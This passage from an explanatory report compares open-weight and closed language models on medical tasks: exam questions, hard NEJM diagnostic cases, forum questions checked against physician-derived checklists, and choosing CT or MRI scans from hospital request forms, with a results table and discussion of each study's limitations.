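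Simple tricks don't seem to account for the models' high scores. Always picking the longest option would have scored 35%, compared with 95% for the best model. The models also didn't make typically human mistakes. When they were wrong, they chose the most popular wrong answer among human candidates about as often as the researchers estimated they would by chance.

This study is a reason to be careful about comparing any model with a doctor by exam scores, but it tested only closed models, so it doesn't help compare open models with closed ones. To do that, researchers would need to run the same analysis on an open model such as DeepSeek V4 Pro and see whether the same questions are hard for it as for GPT-5.2.

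### Hard diagnostic cases

Tasks outside exams test medical ability more directly, although far fewer studies have compared open and closed models on them. *Comparison of Frontier Open-Source and Proprietary Large Language Models for Complex Diagnoses* (Buckley, Crowe and colleagues, 2025) used cases from Massachusetts General Hospital that the *New England Journal of Medicine* publishes as diagnostic puzzles. Each model read a detailed account of the patient and listed possible diagnoses, which two physicians graded.

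Llama 3.1 405B included the correct diagnosis in 49 of 70 cases (70%) and GPT-4 in 45 (64%), a difference that could easily be due to chance. Llama put it first in 41% of cases and GPT-4 in 37%. To check for memorisation, Buckley and colleagues also gave Llama 22 cases published after its training data ended, and it included the correct diagnosis in 73% of them. *Open-Source AI Matches Top Proprietary LLM in Solving Tough Medical Cases*, Gaige's news report from Harvard Medical School, describes a comparison of both models on all 92 cases, but only Llama was tested on the newer 22.

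The study's main weakness is that it compared Llama 3.1 405B with GPT-4, which was sixteen months older and which OpenAI had already replaced with GPT-4o by the time of the test in August 2024. Like the exam results, the study shows that an open model had caught up with an older closed one.

The task also resembles an exam in some ways. The case descriptions are well written and contain the information needed, and a correct diagnosis counts wherever it appears in the list. In one case the correct diagnosis was neurosyphilis, and GPT-4 received full marks for listing syphilis tenth, after suggestions such as sarcoidosis and Lyme disease.

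### Questions from medical forums

The forum cases that Yan and colleagues collected are closer to everyday questions. For each case, they turned verified physicians' advice into a checklist that gave points for correct advice and deducted points for mistakes. GPT-4.1 then marked the models' replies against these checklists.

GPT-5.2 did best, with 39.2% of the available points. The best open-weight models were Baichuan M3, with 25.6%, and GPT-OSS 120B, with 25.0%. The gap of almost 14 points separates GPT-5.2 and its predecessor, GPT-5.1, from all the other models, both closed and open. Gemini 3 Pro scored 18.3%, less than either open model, although it had led the tasks with checkable answers in *Medmarks*. An OpenAI model marked the answers, which may have favoured OpenAI's style of answer.

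### Choosing the right scan

The widest gap comes from a radiology task. *Influence of structured output constraints* (Bahaaeldin, Nowak and colleagues, 2026) tested models on 100 request forms written to resemble real ones from University Hospital Bonn, with their typing errors, abbreviations and missing details. For each form, a model had to choose between CT and MRI, name the body part, decide on the use of contrast dye and judge how urgent the scan was. Two experienced radiologists set the correct answers.

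The table gives the percentage of forms on which each model or junior doctor was right. The first five columns cover free-text answers. For the last column, models had to choose answers from fixed lists, in a format that hospital software can read.

| | CT or MRI | Body part | Contrast | Urgency | All four | All four, fixed format |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-Thinking (closed) | 100 | 100 | 95 | 80 | 76 | 53 |
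| Gemini 2.5 Pro (closed) | 94 | 98 | 87 | 72 | 53 | 66 |
| Qwen3 235B Thinking (open) | 93 | 94 | 88 | 54 | 41 | 40 |
| gpt-oss-120b (open) | 95 | 97 | 86 | 51 | 40 | 41 |
| MedGemma 27B (open) | 87 | 88 | 73 | 67 | 31 | 34 |
| Third-year resident | 98 | 98 | 95 | 88 | 80 | |
| First-year resident | 92 | 53 | 47 | 60 | 19 | |

Release dates can't explain this gap, because OpenAI released GPT-5 and gpt-oss-120b in the same month and Alibaba released its Qwen model a month earlier. However, the study left out DeepSeek's models, which have scored closest to the leading closed models on exams.

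Most of the gap comes from differences in judging urgency. For GPT-5, Qwen and gpt-oss-120b, multiplying each model's four separate scores gives almost exactly its score for getting all four right. If Qwen had judged urgency as well as GPT-5 did, the same multiplication would give it about 61% instead of 41%, and the gap would shrink from 35 points to 15.

Urgency is also the least clear-cut of the four. The forms contain few clues to it, and models often treated routine requests, such as scans to plan an operation, as emergencies. The radiologists could accept a reasonable alternative for contrast or body part, but any disagreement about urgency counted as an error. The closed models may therefore have been better at predicting how this department sets its priorities. A hospital could explain those priorities to an open model in its instructions.

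The fixed format narrowed the gap to 25 points, with Gemini in the lead. GPT-5 lost 23 points, which left it 12 ahead of gpt-oss-120b, a difference that could be due to chance with 100 forms. A hospital feeding answers directly into its booking system would need this format or, as Bahaaeldin and colleagues suggest, a second step that converts free text into it.

GPT-5 led gpt-oss-120b by only 2 to 5 points on Vals AI's MedQA test, compared with 36 points on the free-text request forms. The two gaps are much closer when measured by errors. The open model made between 1.6 and 2.4 times as many errors as GPT-5 on the exam and 2.5 times as many on the forms. The exam made the open model's weakness look small because both models scored close to full marks.
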